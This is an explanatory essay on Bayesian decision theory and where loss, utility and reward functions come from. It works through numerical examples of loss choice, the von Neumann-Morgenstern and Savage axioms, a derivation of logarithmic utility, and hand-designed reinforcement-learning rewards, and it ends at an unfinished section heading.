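# Where a Bayesian decision maker's utility function comes from, and whether it can be learned

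## How a Bayesian decision maker ranks options, and what it must be given

Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical account of how to choose under uncertainty. An agent is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a computer program. It assigns probabilities to the possible states of the world and revises them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Its utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. The agent ranks its actions by expected utility and takes the highest-ranked one. Statisticians usually reverse the sign and use a loss function, or cost function, which assigns a number for how bad each action would be in each state of the world. The agent then chooses the action with the smallest expected loss.

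The theory's probability and utility halves have separate origins. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) traces the probability half to Thomas Bayes, whose theorem was published in the eighteenth century, after his death, and to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who extended it across the sciences. According to *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (Ginestet, 2011), the utility half grew out of game theory, with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, and Leonard Savage adapted it to statistics ten years later.

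Bayesian decision theory includes a rule for updating beliefs but none for choosing a loss function. Ginestet writes that decision theory "puts no constraints on the nature of the loss function". People rarely notice this gap because they already have preferences when they face a decision. A program doesn't, so someone has to write its loss function or find a way for the program to acquire one.

### The procedure

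In lecture slides at the University of Edinburgh, Gutmann (2025) presents a decision under uncertainty as a game. The player acts, a hidden quantity is then revealed, and the player incurs a loss that depends on both the action and the quantity. In his medical example, the hidden quantity is whether a person has a cognitive impairment, and the actions are possible lifestyle changes.

Tarko (2007), in *An Adaption of the Jaynes Decision Algorithm*, sets out the agent's side of this game in six steps, following the physicist E. T. Jaynes:

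1. List the possible states of the world.
2. Assign each state a prior probability, the probability it has before the new evidence. Tarko uses the prior with the greatest entropy, which is the most spread-out one that fits what the agent already knows.
3. Update on the evidence by Bayes' rule to get the posterior probabilities.
4. List the possible actions.
5. Specify a loss for every pair of an action and a state.
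6. Take the action with the least expected loss.

In symbols, step 3 is

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / Σ p(y | θ′) p(θ′)

and step 6 looks for the action a that makes this quantity smallest:

**ρ(a) = Σ L(θ, a) p(θ | y)**

Here θ (theta) is a state of the world and y is the evidence. The prior is p(θ), the likelihood p(y | θ) is the probability of seeing that evidence if θ were the true state, and the posterior is p(θ | y). L(θ, a) is the loss from taking action a when the state is θ, and ρ(a) (rho) is the posterior expected loss of a. Σ is a sum over all the states, indexed by θ′ in the first formula; for a continuous quantity, an integral replaces it. If we use utilities instead of losses, U(θ, a) = −L(θ, a) is the utility of the outcome that a produces in state θ, and the best action is the one with the largest expected utility.

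A Bayesian decision maker averages over the unknown state, holding the observed evidence fixed. Frequentists, the main rival school, instead average over the evidence that might have turned up, holding the state fixed. Ginestet notes that this makes it hard to choose, because the best decision then depends on the true state, which nobody knows.

Steps 2, 3 and 6 are calculations, while steps 1 and 4 require somebody to draw up lists. For step 5, Tarko says that the loss function "tells what you want to accomplish" but doesn't say how to get one. The same gap appears in Jaynes's chapter *Decision theory, historical background* (2003), which returns to a factory robot that must accept a batch, reject it or run another test. The robot can use probability theory to calculate how likely the batch is to be bad, but the probability at which it should switch decisions also depends on what mistakes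 and further tests cost.

Suppose that accepting a bad batch carries a loss of 9, rejecting a good one carries a loss of 1, and there is no time for more tests. If p is the probability that the batch is bad, accepting has an expected loss of 9p and rejecting has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the robot should reject when p is above 0.1. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 0.5. A robot that sets p at 0.3 would therefore reject the batch in the first case and accept it in the second.

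### One set of beliefs and four losses

A town's roads will need 0 tonnes of salt tonight if they stay dry, 10 if there is frost and 40 if it snows. The town's engineer first gives each of these three states a probability of one third. She then reads a barometer and gets a value that occurs on 80% of dry nights, 70% of frosty nights and 50% of snowy nights. The equal priors cancel in Bayes' rule, so she divides each likelihood by their sum, 2. The posterior probabilities are 0.8/2 = 0.4 for 0 tonnes, 0.7/2 = 0.35 for 10 and 0.5/2 = 0.25 for 40.

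How much should she order? The probabilities alone don't settle it.

Suppose first that a wrong answer has a loss of 1, however large the error, and a correct answer has a loss of 0. The expected loss of an answer is then the probability that it is wrong, which is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6 for 0 tonnes, 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 for 10, and 0.4 + 0.35 = 0.75 for 40. Any other number is certain to be wrong, so its expected loss is 1. She should answer 0 tonnes because that has the lowest expected loss.

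Now suppose the loss is the absolute error, so each tonne too many or too few adds 1. Ordering 0 has an expected loss of 0.35 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 13.5. Ordering 10 has 0.4 × 10 + 0.25 × 30 = 11.5, and ordering 40 has 0.4 × 40 + 0.35 × 30 = 26.5. Between 0 and 10, each extra tonne lowers the expected loss by 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and between 10 and 40, each extra tonne raises it by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the best order is 10.

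With squared error, a miss of 30 tonnes counts nine times as much as a miss of 10. The expected loss of ordering a tonnes is 0.4a² + 0.35(a − 10)² + 0.25(a − 40)², which simplifies to a² − 27a + 435. Its slope, 2a − 27, is zero at a = 13.5, so she should order 13.5 tonnes, even though she is certain the need will be some other amount. The expected loss of that order is 252.75, compared with 265 for ordering 10 tonnes.

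Finally, suppose that running short is dangerous, so each missing tonne adds a loss of 4, while each surplus tonne still adds a loss of 1. Ordering 10 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 + 4 × 0.25 × 30 = 34. Ordering 40 can't leave the town short, and its expected loss is 0.4 × 40 + 0.35 × 30 = 26.5. Each tonne from 10 up to 40 adds 0.75 to the expected loss from surplus and removes 4 × 0.25 = 1 from the expected loss from shortage, so ordering 40 is best.

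| Order (tonnes) | Any miss costs 1 | Absolute error | Squared error | Shortage costs four times surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.60** | 13.5 | 435 | 54 |
| 10 | 0.65 | **11.5** | 265 | 34 |
| 13.5 | 1.00 | 13.25 | **252.75** | 33.125 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 26.5 | 955 | **26.5** |

The engineer believed the same thing about the weather in every column. Only the loss changed.

These answers follow general rules. According to Ginestet, the best answer is the mode of the posterior (its most probable value) if every miss is penalized equally, the median if the loss is absolute error, and the mean if it is squared error. When underestimates and overestimates have different costs, *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) gives the best answer as the value at the C₁/(C₁ + C₂) percentile of the posterior, where C₁ is the cost per unit of an underestimate and C₂ that of an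 overestimate. Here that is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, or the 80th percentile. The cumulative probability is 0.4 at 0 tonnes and 0.75 at 10, and it first passes 0.8 at 40, so the best order is 40 tonnes. The best order switches from 10 to 40 when a shortage costs exactly three times as much as a surplus, and at that ratio every order from 10 to 40 has the same expected cost.

*Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (Kuśmierczyk, Sakaya and Klami, 2019) also lists another loss, LinEx, which grows exponentially with the size of errors in one direction and roughly in proportion to the size of errors in the other. A parameter, c, sets the direction and the steepness. On the engineer's beliefs, c = 0.1 gives an order of about 6.3 tonnes and c = −0.1 gives about 27.1. Raising c further moves the order as close to 0 as one likes, and lowering it further moves the order as close to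 40 as one likes. So every amount strictly between 0 and 40 tonnes is the best order under some loss function, with no change in what she believes.

Textbook problems often hide this. *Three Lectures on Probability and Statistics* (2016) points out that the mode, median and mean can differ widely when a distribution is lopsided. In the bell-shaped normal distribution they coincide, so an analyst gets the same answer without choosing between them. Convenience also influences which loss analysts use. Ginestet reports that squared error is the most popular loss in epidemiology, where analysts like it because its answers are easy to compute.

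The choice of loss function can change the decision, though. When Ginestet used data on MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant infection, to sort British hospitals into those above and below a risk threshold, posterior means put more hospitals above the threshold than posterior medians did. The medians were the best choice for this task because they minimize the expected number of misclassified hospitals, while the means minimize expected squared error.

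### Changes to the numbers that make no difference

Some changes to a utility function leave every choice as it was. If U′ = αU + β, with α a positive number and β any number, then the expected value of U′ for each action is α times the expected value of U, plus β. Every action gets the same β, which cannot alter the order, and multiplying by a positive α stretches the gaps between actions without reversing them. In the salt example, multiplying the absolute error by 100 and adding 7 turns the expected losses 13.5, 11.5 and 26.5 into 1,357, 1,157 and 2,657. The order of 10 tonnes still wins. (A negative α would turn the ranking upside down, and α = 0 would make all actions tie.)

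The zero point and unit of a utility function are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter. Squaring the absolute error still makes larger errors worse than smaller ones, but it changes those gaps, which moved the best order from 10 to 13.5.

The result assumes that the agent averages over its exact posterior, which it can compute only for simple models. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues study a method that fits an approximate posterior to be most accurate where accuracy matters most for the coming decision. In that method the added constant does matter. A large β makes the differences between outcomes negligible by comparison, and the method then fits the posterior without regard to the decision.

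### Evidence can correct a prior but not a loss

The prior also has to come from somewhere, so one might think the loss function no worse off. The difference lies in what evidence does to each. Sosa and colleagues work through the case of estimating an unknown mean θ from n measurements with normally distributed errors of variance 1, starting from a normal prior with mean μ and variance τ². The posterior mean is

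(μ/τ² + nȳ) / (1/τ² + n)

where ȳ is the average of the measurements. This is a weighted average, in which the prior guess has weight 1/τ² and the data have weight n. With τ² = 1 and 99 measurements, the prior guess contributes one part in a hundred. Two people who began with different guesses end up close together (provided that neither of them had ruled the truth out at the start).

The loss does not converge in this way, because L does not appear in Bayes' rule and measurements of θ carry no information about how bad it would be to get θ wrong. The engineer could install a hundred barometers and become nearly certain of snow. All four losses would then give about 40 tonnes, but only because so little uncertainty remained. On any night when she was still in doubt, they would again give different amounts.

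*Underpinnings of Loss Function* (2009), a set of lecture slides for a statistics course at the University of British Columbia, opens with the question of why we should assume a loss function at all, and answers it with a theorem. According to the theorem, anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms of consistency chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem establishes that such a function exists, but doesn't pick one out for an agent that has no preferences yet.

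### Rewards, value functions and "learned value"

The engineer decides once. Many programs act over and over, and each action affects the situations they meet later. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains such programs by trial and error, breaks the utility up into rewards. A reward is a number that the agent receives or computes at each step, and the agent tries to make the sum over time large. The sum is the return:

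G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes maximising the expected sum of rewards as an instance of maximising expected utility. The return takes the place of the utility of a whole course of events.

Like the loss, the reward has to come from outside the theory. Murphy writes that the user has to define it, and *WATERFALL* (2026), a paper on automating reward design, counts that task among the most persistent bottlenecks in reinforcement learning.

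Researchers use the phrase "learned value" for three different things: a value function, a reward or utility function fitted to human data, and a signal that the agent generates for itself. Their use of the phrase therefore doesn't by itself show that programs already learn their own values.

A value function estimates the return to expect from a given situation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned one by playing against itself, and came to evaluate positions better than any human. But its programmers supplied the rules of the game, which set the scores for winning and losing that the value function predicted.

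For example, suppose a program starts in a hall. Its first step takes it into the west room or the east room and earns nothing. Its second step takes it out of the building and earns 1 from the west room or 0 from the east room. The west room therefore has a value of 1 and the east room a value of 0. With γ = 0.9, going west from the hall is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going east is worth 0, so the program should go west.

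It can learn this without a map. In temporal-difference learning, one of the standard methods that Murphy covers, the program corrects its estimate V(s) for a situation s each time it moves on to the next situation s′ and collects a reward r:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate η (eta) sets how far each correction moves an estimate. Suppose η is 0.5, all the estimates start at 0, and the program repeatedly leaves through the west room. After one trip, the estimate for the west room is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, and the hall is still at 0. On the second trip, the hall rises to 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225 and the west room to 0.75. After the third, the hall is at 0.45 and the west room at 0.875, and with more trips they approach 0.9 and 1. The reward at the exit raises the estimate for the west room first, and then the estimate for the hall, where the program has to make its choice.

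If the reward of 1 is removed, every correction becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0. After a million trips the estimates are still 0, and the program has no basis for preferring either room. If someone instead moves the 1 to the east room, the same program learns to prefer east. The program learns how an early step affects a later reward, but someone still has to specify what that reward is.

The designer must also choose the discount factor, γ. Murphy illustrates it with a corridor of three squares and a reward of 1 for leaving at one end. At γ = 0, only the step out of the last square has any value. At γ = 1, every move is worth 1 because the agent can always reach the exit eventually, so the values don't show which way to go. At γ = 0.9, the move with the highest value in each square is the one along the shortest route to the exit.

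When a reward function is fitted to human data, the reward itself is learned. Murphy's example is MineCLIP, a reward model for the video game Minecraft. It is hard to tell from a single moment of play whether a player has managed to "shear the sheep to obtain wool", and nobody wrote a formula for it. The researchers trained MineCLIP on a large collection of videos paired with text, and the reward is its score for how well the last few frames match a written goal. A program can then learn a value function from that reward, so one system may contain both a learned reward and a learned value function.

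The signal that an agent generates for itself is usually called intrinsic reward. One common form is an exploration bonus, which is large for an action the agent has seldom tried in its present situation and shrinks with repetition. In the two-room building, with no reward for leaving by either exit, a program with such a bonus will keep choosing whichever room it has entered less often. This preference doesn't come from any outside reward, although a person wrote the formula for the bonus.

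## Deriving the utility function from axioms, or measuring it by questions

The usual argument that a rational agent has a utility function rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The agent in the theorem already has preferences. It compares lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities, and its preferences obey four axioms. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, illustrate some of them with an apple, a banana and some chocolate:

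- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin that yields an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to the same coin with a banana on heads. This holds for a coin of any bias.
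- Continuity: if it ranks the apple above the banana and the banana above the chocolate, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between the banana and a lottery that yields the apple with probability p and the chocolate otherwise.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B exactly when

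Σ p_A(x) u(x) ≥ Σ p_B(x) u(x)

where p_A(x) and p_B(x) are the probabilities of outcome x in the two lotteries. Only the zero point and the unit of u remain free.

The theorem derives a utility function from an agent's preferences, and its axioms exclude only inconsistent preferences. If an agent with utility function u satisfies the axioms, an agent with the opposite preferences does too, with utility function −u. An agent that prefers patients to die can therefore satisfy the axioms, as can one that prefers them to recover. A program that is indifferent among all outcomes also satisfies them, with the same utility for every outcome.

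### Measuring a utility with a standard gamble

If a person has preferences, the continuity axiom provides a way to measure them. Decision analysts find the probability at which the person is indifferent between a sure outcome and a lottery, a method they call the standard gamble.

The engineer who had to order road salt can use it to find one of her losses. Suppose the best outcome of the night is to have exactly the salt she needs, and the worst is to be 40 tonnes short. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, so she can give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. Having 40 tonnes left over falls in between. She asks herself whether she would rather have that surplus for certain or take a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. At p = 0.5 she takes the surplus, and at p = 0.9 she takes the gamble. After a few more questions, she decides that she is indifferent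 at p = 0.75. The utility of the surplus is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75.

The surplus is a loss of 0.25 relative to the best outcome and the shortage is a loss of 1, so the shortage is four times as bad. This ratio made 40 tonnes the best order earlier.

Each answer gives the utility of only one outcome, so she needs another question to find the utility of having 10 tonnes left over. Further questions can also check whether her answers are consistent. Suppose she is indifferent between 10 tonnes left over and a gamble with a 0.75 chance of the best outcome and a 0.25 chance of 40 tonnes left over. The utility of 10 tonnes left over is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375. If someone asks her what probability of the best outcome would make her indifferent between 10 tonnes left over and a gamble between the best and worst outcomes, she should say 0.9375. If she says 0.99, her answers conflict,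 and the theory has no rule for which one to revise.

People do give conflicting answers. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite the Allais paradox as a case that the independence axiom excludes. In its usual form, many people prefer 1 million for certain to a lottery with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. With amounts in millions, the first preference implies

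0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0)

and the second implies the reverse. No utility function fits both, so there is none for an interviewer to find. Bowling and colleagues answer findings of this sort by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour of someone who pursues it. A person may have a coherent goal and choose badly. That is reasonable, but an interviewer then needs some way to tell which answers express the goal and which are mistakes.

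A consistent person may not know the answers either. *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (Wechsler, 1991) describes the statistician Herman Rubin's view that someone who follows the axioms has a true utility function without knowing what it is. Rubin thought that finding it exactly might take an infinitely fast and free computer.

### Choices alone do not separate belief from utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries take the probabilities as given. Leonard Savage wanted to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. In the preface to the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, he still regarded personal probability as the best guide yet known to applying probability soundly (Savage, 1972).

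Karni (2008), in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, summarises Savage's theorem. The agent chooses among acts, where an act f assigns a consequence f(s) to each state of the world s. If its preferences among acts obey Savage's axioms, it ranks them by

Σ π(s) u(f(s))

for some probabilities π and some utility function u. (Savage's own version has infinitely many states and an integral in place of the sum.) The utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit, and given that function, so are the probabilities. This seems to allow an observer to work out from a person's bets both what the person believes and what the person wants.

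Karni objects that the uniqueness depends on assuming, by convention, that a consequence has the same utility in every state. No choice the person makes could confirm or refute this assumption.

Suppose a farmer is indifferent between a ticket that pays 100 if the summer is wet and one that pays 100 if it is dry. He may think wet and dry summers are equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or he may give a wet summer a probability of 0.8 and a dry one 0.2, but need money less in a wet summer, when his harvest is good, than in a dry one, when it fails. Suppose his utilities in this second account are 0.625 times those in the first for a wet summer, and 2.5 times for a dry one. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, the same as the probabilities in the first account. Expected utility depends only on the products of probability and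 utility, so every bet has the same expected utility under both accounts.

Karni's general formula can produce any number of such accounts. For each state s, one chooses any positive number k(s), divides the utilities in that state by k(s), and multiplies the state's probability by k(s), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. In the farmer's case, k is 1.6 for a wet summer and 0.4 for a dry one.

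More evidence doesn't distinguish the two accounts. Suppose the farmer hears a forecast that is twice as likely before a dry summer as before a wet one. Bayes' rule doubles the odds of a dry summer in both accounts, so they still agree.

It matters which account is true if a programmer wants to give the farmer's goals to a machine that forecasts better than he does. Suppose the machine finds that a dry summer has a probability of 0.5. On the first account it should be indifferent between the tickets, but on the second it should value the dry-summer ticket at four times the other, because 0.5 × 2.5 is four times 0.5 × 0.625. The farmer's past bets don't show which of these he would want. The same ambiguity affects machine-learning methods that infer utilities from behaviour. Karni mentions a case from insurance, where clients can influence their own risks. An insurer who attributes the wrong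 beliefs and utilities to a client may predict the client's present choices correctly but mispredict later ones, once new information arrives. The insurer may then offer a policy that the client accepts but that gives the client the wrong incentives.

Karni solves this by observing a richer set of choices. His decision maker plans what to do after each possible observation, and each plan combines an action that can change the chances of an effect with a bet on that effect. After a cholesterol test, for example, a person may start a diet, which lowers the risk of a heart attack, and buy health insurance, which is a bet on having one. Under Karni's axioms, such choices identify bets whose payments exactly offset the effects' direct impact on the person, and from these bets he obtains a unique set of probabilities. This requires further assumptions, including that the strength of a person's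 preference between two sums of money, given a particular state of health, doesn't depend on the action taken or the observation made.

Rubin reached the same ambiguity from the other direction. According to Wechsler, he was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian decision theory and made his axioms as weak as possible. Instead of preferences, they concern which options a person picks from each set. They still led him to the maximisation of utility, but didn't split that utility into values and probabilities. The reason is that one can multiply the utilities in state i by any positive number aᵢ without changing what the person would choose if that state were certain. The overall utility is then

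U = Σ πᵢ aᵢ Uᵢ

and only the products πᵢaᵢ affect choices. They are weights, and they need not add up to 1. Rubin compared this to combining the utilities of different people, whose scales have no common unit. He didn't consider the result a defect, because a person can act coherently without separating the two factors. He was right about acting, but a machine that will update its own beliefs needs the utilities on their own.

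### What Wald held fixed, and what Jaynes could not derive

Abraham Wald instead took the loss function as given and asked which decision rules a statistician could reasonably use. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Wald's complete class theorem shows that, under technical conditions, the admissible rules are those that minimise expected loss for some prior, or are limits of such rules.

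In the earlier factory example, the robot loses 9 by accepting a bad batch and 1 by rejecting a good one. Neither action is better in both cases, so both are admissible and the prior decides between them. If the robot could also reject the batch and pay 1 to burn it, that action would lose 2 on a good batch and 1 on a bad one. This is worse than plain rejection in both cases, so no prior makes it best.

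That conclusion depends on the losses. Suppose a rejected bad batch could return to the market, so that rejecting it without burning it has a loss of 3. The losses from plain rejection are now 1 and 3, and burning is the best action whenever the probability of a bad batch is above one third. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one set of losses to the other.

Jaynes (1968) concluded in *Prior Probabilities* that once the loss function, the sampling distribution (the probability of each possible result in each state) and the sample are given, only the prior remains to be determined. He set out to do this with formal principles. His basic requirement was that people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities.

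In one of Jaynes's examples, an impurity atom can occupy any of many positions x in a crystal, and X-ray experiments have found that the average value of cos(kx), where k is a fixed number, is 0.3. The maximum-entropy distribution with that average gives each position a probability proportional to exp(0.63 cos(kx)), where 0.63 is determined by the average of 0.3. Two physicists who apply the maximum-entropy principle to that measurement get the same prior, regardless of temperament. For continuous quantities, Jaynes added the principle that if a change such as a new unit of length turns a problem into an equivalent one, the prior must take the same form in both. He claimed that in a certain class of problems this makes priors as objective as sampling distributions.

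Jaynes's textbook, *Probability Theory* (2003), includes a section titled "Decision theory is not fundamental". Van Erp, Linger and van Gelder (2015) report in *An Outline of the Bayesian Decision Theory* that his reason was that he knew of no formal principles for putting numbers on a loss function, even in purely economic problems, because the utility of money was itself ill-defined.

The forum post *We Are Less Wrong than E. T. Jaynes on Loss Functions in Human Society* quotes another passage from the book, in which Jaynes says that people with similar priors get along well and that the opposite is true of loss functions. Maximum entropy can't directly supply a loss function, because entropy is a property of probability distributions and a list of losses isn't one. Having the same information also doesn't give two people a reason to want the same things.

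### An attempt to derive logarithmic utility

Van Erp and colleagues believe they have found the principle that Jaynes lacked, at least for money. They derive a formula that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, in which the utility of a change in wealth depends on its logarithm.

Let f(x, z) be the perceived change when a person's wealth falls from z to x. They impose two requirements. The first concerns units: the fall from ten dollars to one must feel the same if we count it in cents, so f(cx, cz) = f(x, z) for every positive c. The other concerns intermediate steps: falling from ten dollars to five and then from five to one must amount to the same as falling from ten to one directly. There must therefore be some rule g that combines the steps:

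f(x, z) = g[f(x, y), f(y, z)]

The first requirement makes f depend only on the ratio of the two amounts. If the perceived changes in successive steps add up, f must turn products of ratios into sums, and the only smooth functions that do this are logarithms. With no change set at 0 and losses negative, the result is

f(x, y) = q log(x/y)

where q is a positive constant. In the example, log(1/10) = −2.303, which is the sum of log(5/10) = −0.693 and log(1/5) = −1.609.

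Van Erp and colleagues claim that only a logarithmic function meets their conditions, but those conditions don't require the values of successive changes in wealth to add up. The proportional change in wealth, f(x, y) = x/y − 1, doesn't depend on the unit, is 0 for no change, and is negative for losses. Its values for successive changes combine by a fixed rule, g(a, b) = a + b + ab. Going from ten to five is −0.5, going from five to one is −0.8, and −0.5 − 0.8 + 0.4 = −0.9, which is the direct change from ten to one. This function is linear in final wealth, so someone who maximised its expected value would ignore risk. The logarithm comes from choosing to combine changes by addition, which consistency alone doesn't require.

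Multiplying the steps instead gives a power law, (x/y)^q. Van Erp and colleagues derive this too, and say that it is equivalent to the logarithm except for the scale. The two do rank sure amounts identically, since more money is better on both. But the change from one to the other isn't just a new zero point and unit, so it can reverse choices between gambles. Suppose a person can have 4 for sure or an even chance of 1 or 9:

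| Utility | Sure 4 | Even chance of 1 or 9 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1.386 | 1.099 | Sure 4 |
| Power, q = 1 | 4 | 5 | Gamble |
| Power, q = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Indifferent |

(The starting wealth y is set at 1 here; another value would not change the choices.)

Van Erp and colleagues leave q to be determined by psychological experiments. In the power form, as the table shows, q determines how much risk a person will take. In the logarithmic form, q only sets the unit of utility, so it doesn't affect choices between sums of money, but it does matter when a choice also involves something else, such as safety. An earlier version, *Fact Sheet Research on Bayesian Decision Theory* (2014), obtains q by introspection. If a person with 1,000 dollars a month to spend would barely notice a change of 10 dollars, and that change counts as one unit of utility, q is about 100. With that value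 of q, a student with 300 dollars has a utility of about −110 for losing 200 dollars and about 51 for gaining 200.

The logarithm also makes losing all one's money infinitely bad. Van Erp and colleagues consider this unrealistic, so they add a minimum amount that still matters to a person, perhaps the price of a bag of crisps. That amount doesn't follow from their requirements either.

The 2014 version gives the requirement about units a second reading, in which two people with different wealth feel the same about losing the same proportion of it. This is a claim about people's preferences, and it can be false. Someone who owes 800 dollars in rent may care much more about their wealth falling from 900 dollars to 700 than a richer tenant with the same rent cares about falling from 9,000 to 7,000.

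The derivation also covers only one positive quantity at a time. It doesn't give the exchange rate between money and blocked roads, which the engineer had to find by questioning herself.

Finally, van Erp and colleagues leave open how to choose between two distributions of utility. In 2014 they added together a plausible worst case and a plausible best case. A colleague, Kevin Vanslette, then pointed out that two options can have the same worst and best cases even when one is much more likely to end near the top, and the rule ranks them equally. The 2015 version averages the worst case, the expected value and the best case, which they acknowledge is "just a matter of choice". (For the even gamble between 1 and 9, the new rule gives the same answer as expected utility, so the claim that the two forms are equivalent still fails.) The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do settle this choice, in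 favour of expected utility.

### From preferences to rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a goal in the form of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that we can think of any goal as maximising an expected sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for this to hold.

One can treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. If the preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility. The reward for a step could then be defined as the utility of the history through that step minus the utility of the history before it. But that reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory might be unable to compute it. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov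 reward, which depends only on the latest step.

To guarantee a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that each possible step t have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

where t·A is the history that begins with step t and continues with A. In other words, adding the same step before two histories may shrink the difference between them, but by a factor that doesn't depend on which histories they are. If γ(t) is 1, t is an hour's wait, and a coin toss decides between a concert and a film, the agent doesn't care which of the two has the wait before it.

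Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ represent them through the equation

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Applying this repeatedly gives the return, except that the discount can vary from step to step. They also give an algorithm that constructs the reward and the discount from the preferences. The discount is therefore part of the program's goal, and a designer who picks one for convenience may change that goal.

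Some ordinary goals fail the fifth axiom. Suppose a canteen robot serves soup or salad on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the goal is to serve a different dish each day. The better continuation is then salad after soup and soup after salad. In the equation above, the first step can't reverse the order of the continuations, so no Markov reward expresses the goal. Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal with this structure and note that enlarging the state solves the problem. If the robot's state on Tuesday includes a record of Monday's dish, it is easy to write a reward for serving the other one, but somebody has to realise that the record is needed.

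Goals with a limit on some average can also violate the original four axioms. Suppose a taxi must earn as much as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per trip on average. Route A earns 5 and uses 10 units, and route B earns 8 and uses 12. The taxi prefers A because B is over the limit. Now suppose the taxi takes route C, which earns 5 and uses 4 units, on half its trips, and either A or B on the other half. Mixing C with A earns 5 and uses 7 units on average, while mixing C with B earns 6.5 and uses 8. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the taxi prefers the one with B. This violates the independence axiom, which requires a taxi that prefers A to B to also prefer the mixture with A to the mixture with B.

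The preferences in the theorem may belong to the agent or to its designer. If the agent is a program that starts without preferences, they have to be the designer's, and the completeness axiom then requires the designer to compare every pair of outcomes. Abel and colleagues doubt that this is always appropriate. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who discusses whether values such as happiness and justice are comparable. She points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in a particular respect, such as length or mass. Abel and colleagues ask what common unit could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

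Being unable to rank two things is different from being indifferent between them, though a supporter of the axiom might equate the two. Someone who is indifferent between two careers should prefer either one if it came with an extra hundred dollars a year, but many people who are torn between careers wouldn't find that the money settled it. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge this difference and mention that the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory without completeness in 1962. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers keep using rewards but also consider other ways to describe goals, such as constraints and logical conditions, and check what a goal loses when they write it as a single number.

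## Writing the objective by hand, and why this is thought to limit general intelligence

Designers usually pick a few quantities that the program can measure, give each a weight, and train the program to maximize the weighted sum. Then they watch what it does and change the formula if they don't like the result. They rarely start with a complete ranking of outcomes and derive a reward from it.

### Terms, weights and revisions

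Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, print a typical formula, which they took from earlier work by Alexander Pan and colleagues. It is for a program that sets lockdown rules in a simulated Covid-19 epidemic, from stage 0 (the loosest) to stage 4 (the strictest). The reward at each step is

r = −10C − 10P − 0.1(s/4)^1.5 − 0.02|s − s′|

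where C is the fraction of the population that is critically ill, s is the current stage and s′ is the previous one. P is a penalty for tightening the rules when there is little infection. It applies only if the stage has just risen by one and ρ, the fraction of people infected, critically ill or dead, was below 0.005. In that case P = ((0.005 − ρ)/0.005)².

The weights act as exchange rates. If 1% of the population is critically ill, the cost is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 per step, the same as the cost of a step at stage 4. The exchange rate for P is easy to miss if one reads only the coefficients, which are both 10. Suppose the program tightens the rules by one stage when ρ is 0.001. Then P = 0.8² = 0.64, and the cost is 6.4. Over the simulation's 192 steps, this one decision costs as much as having an extra 0.33% of the population critically ill throughout, or 200,000 people in a country of 60 million.

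A designer who finds that trade unacceptable can lower the weight and retrain the program. But the objection comes from the designer's own view of how to handle an epidemic, which isn't in the formula. Hand design therefore still relies on someone's preferences, which emerge one objection at a time. It works as long as the designer can watch the program and recognise what is wrong.

### Chess and housework

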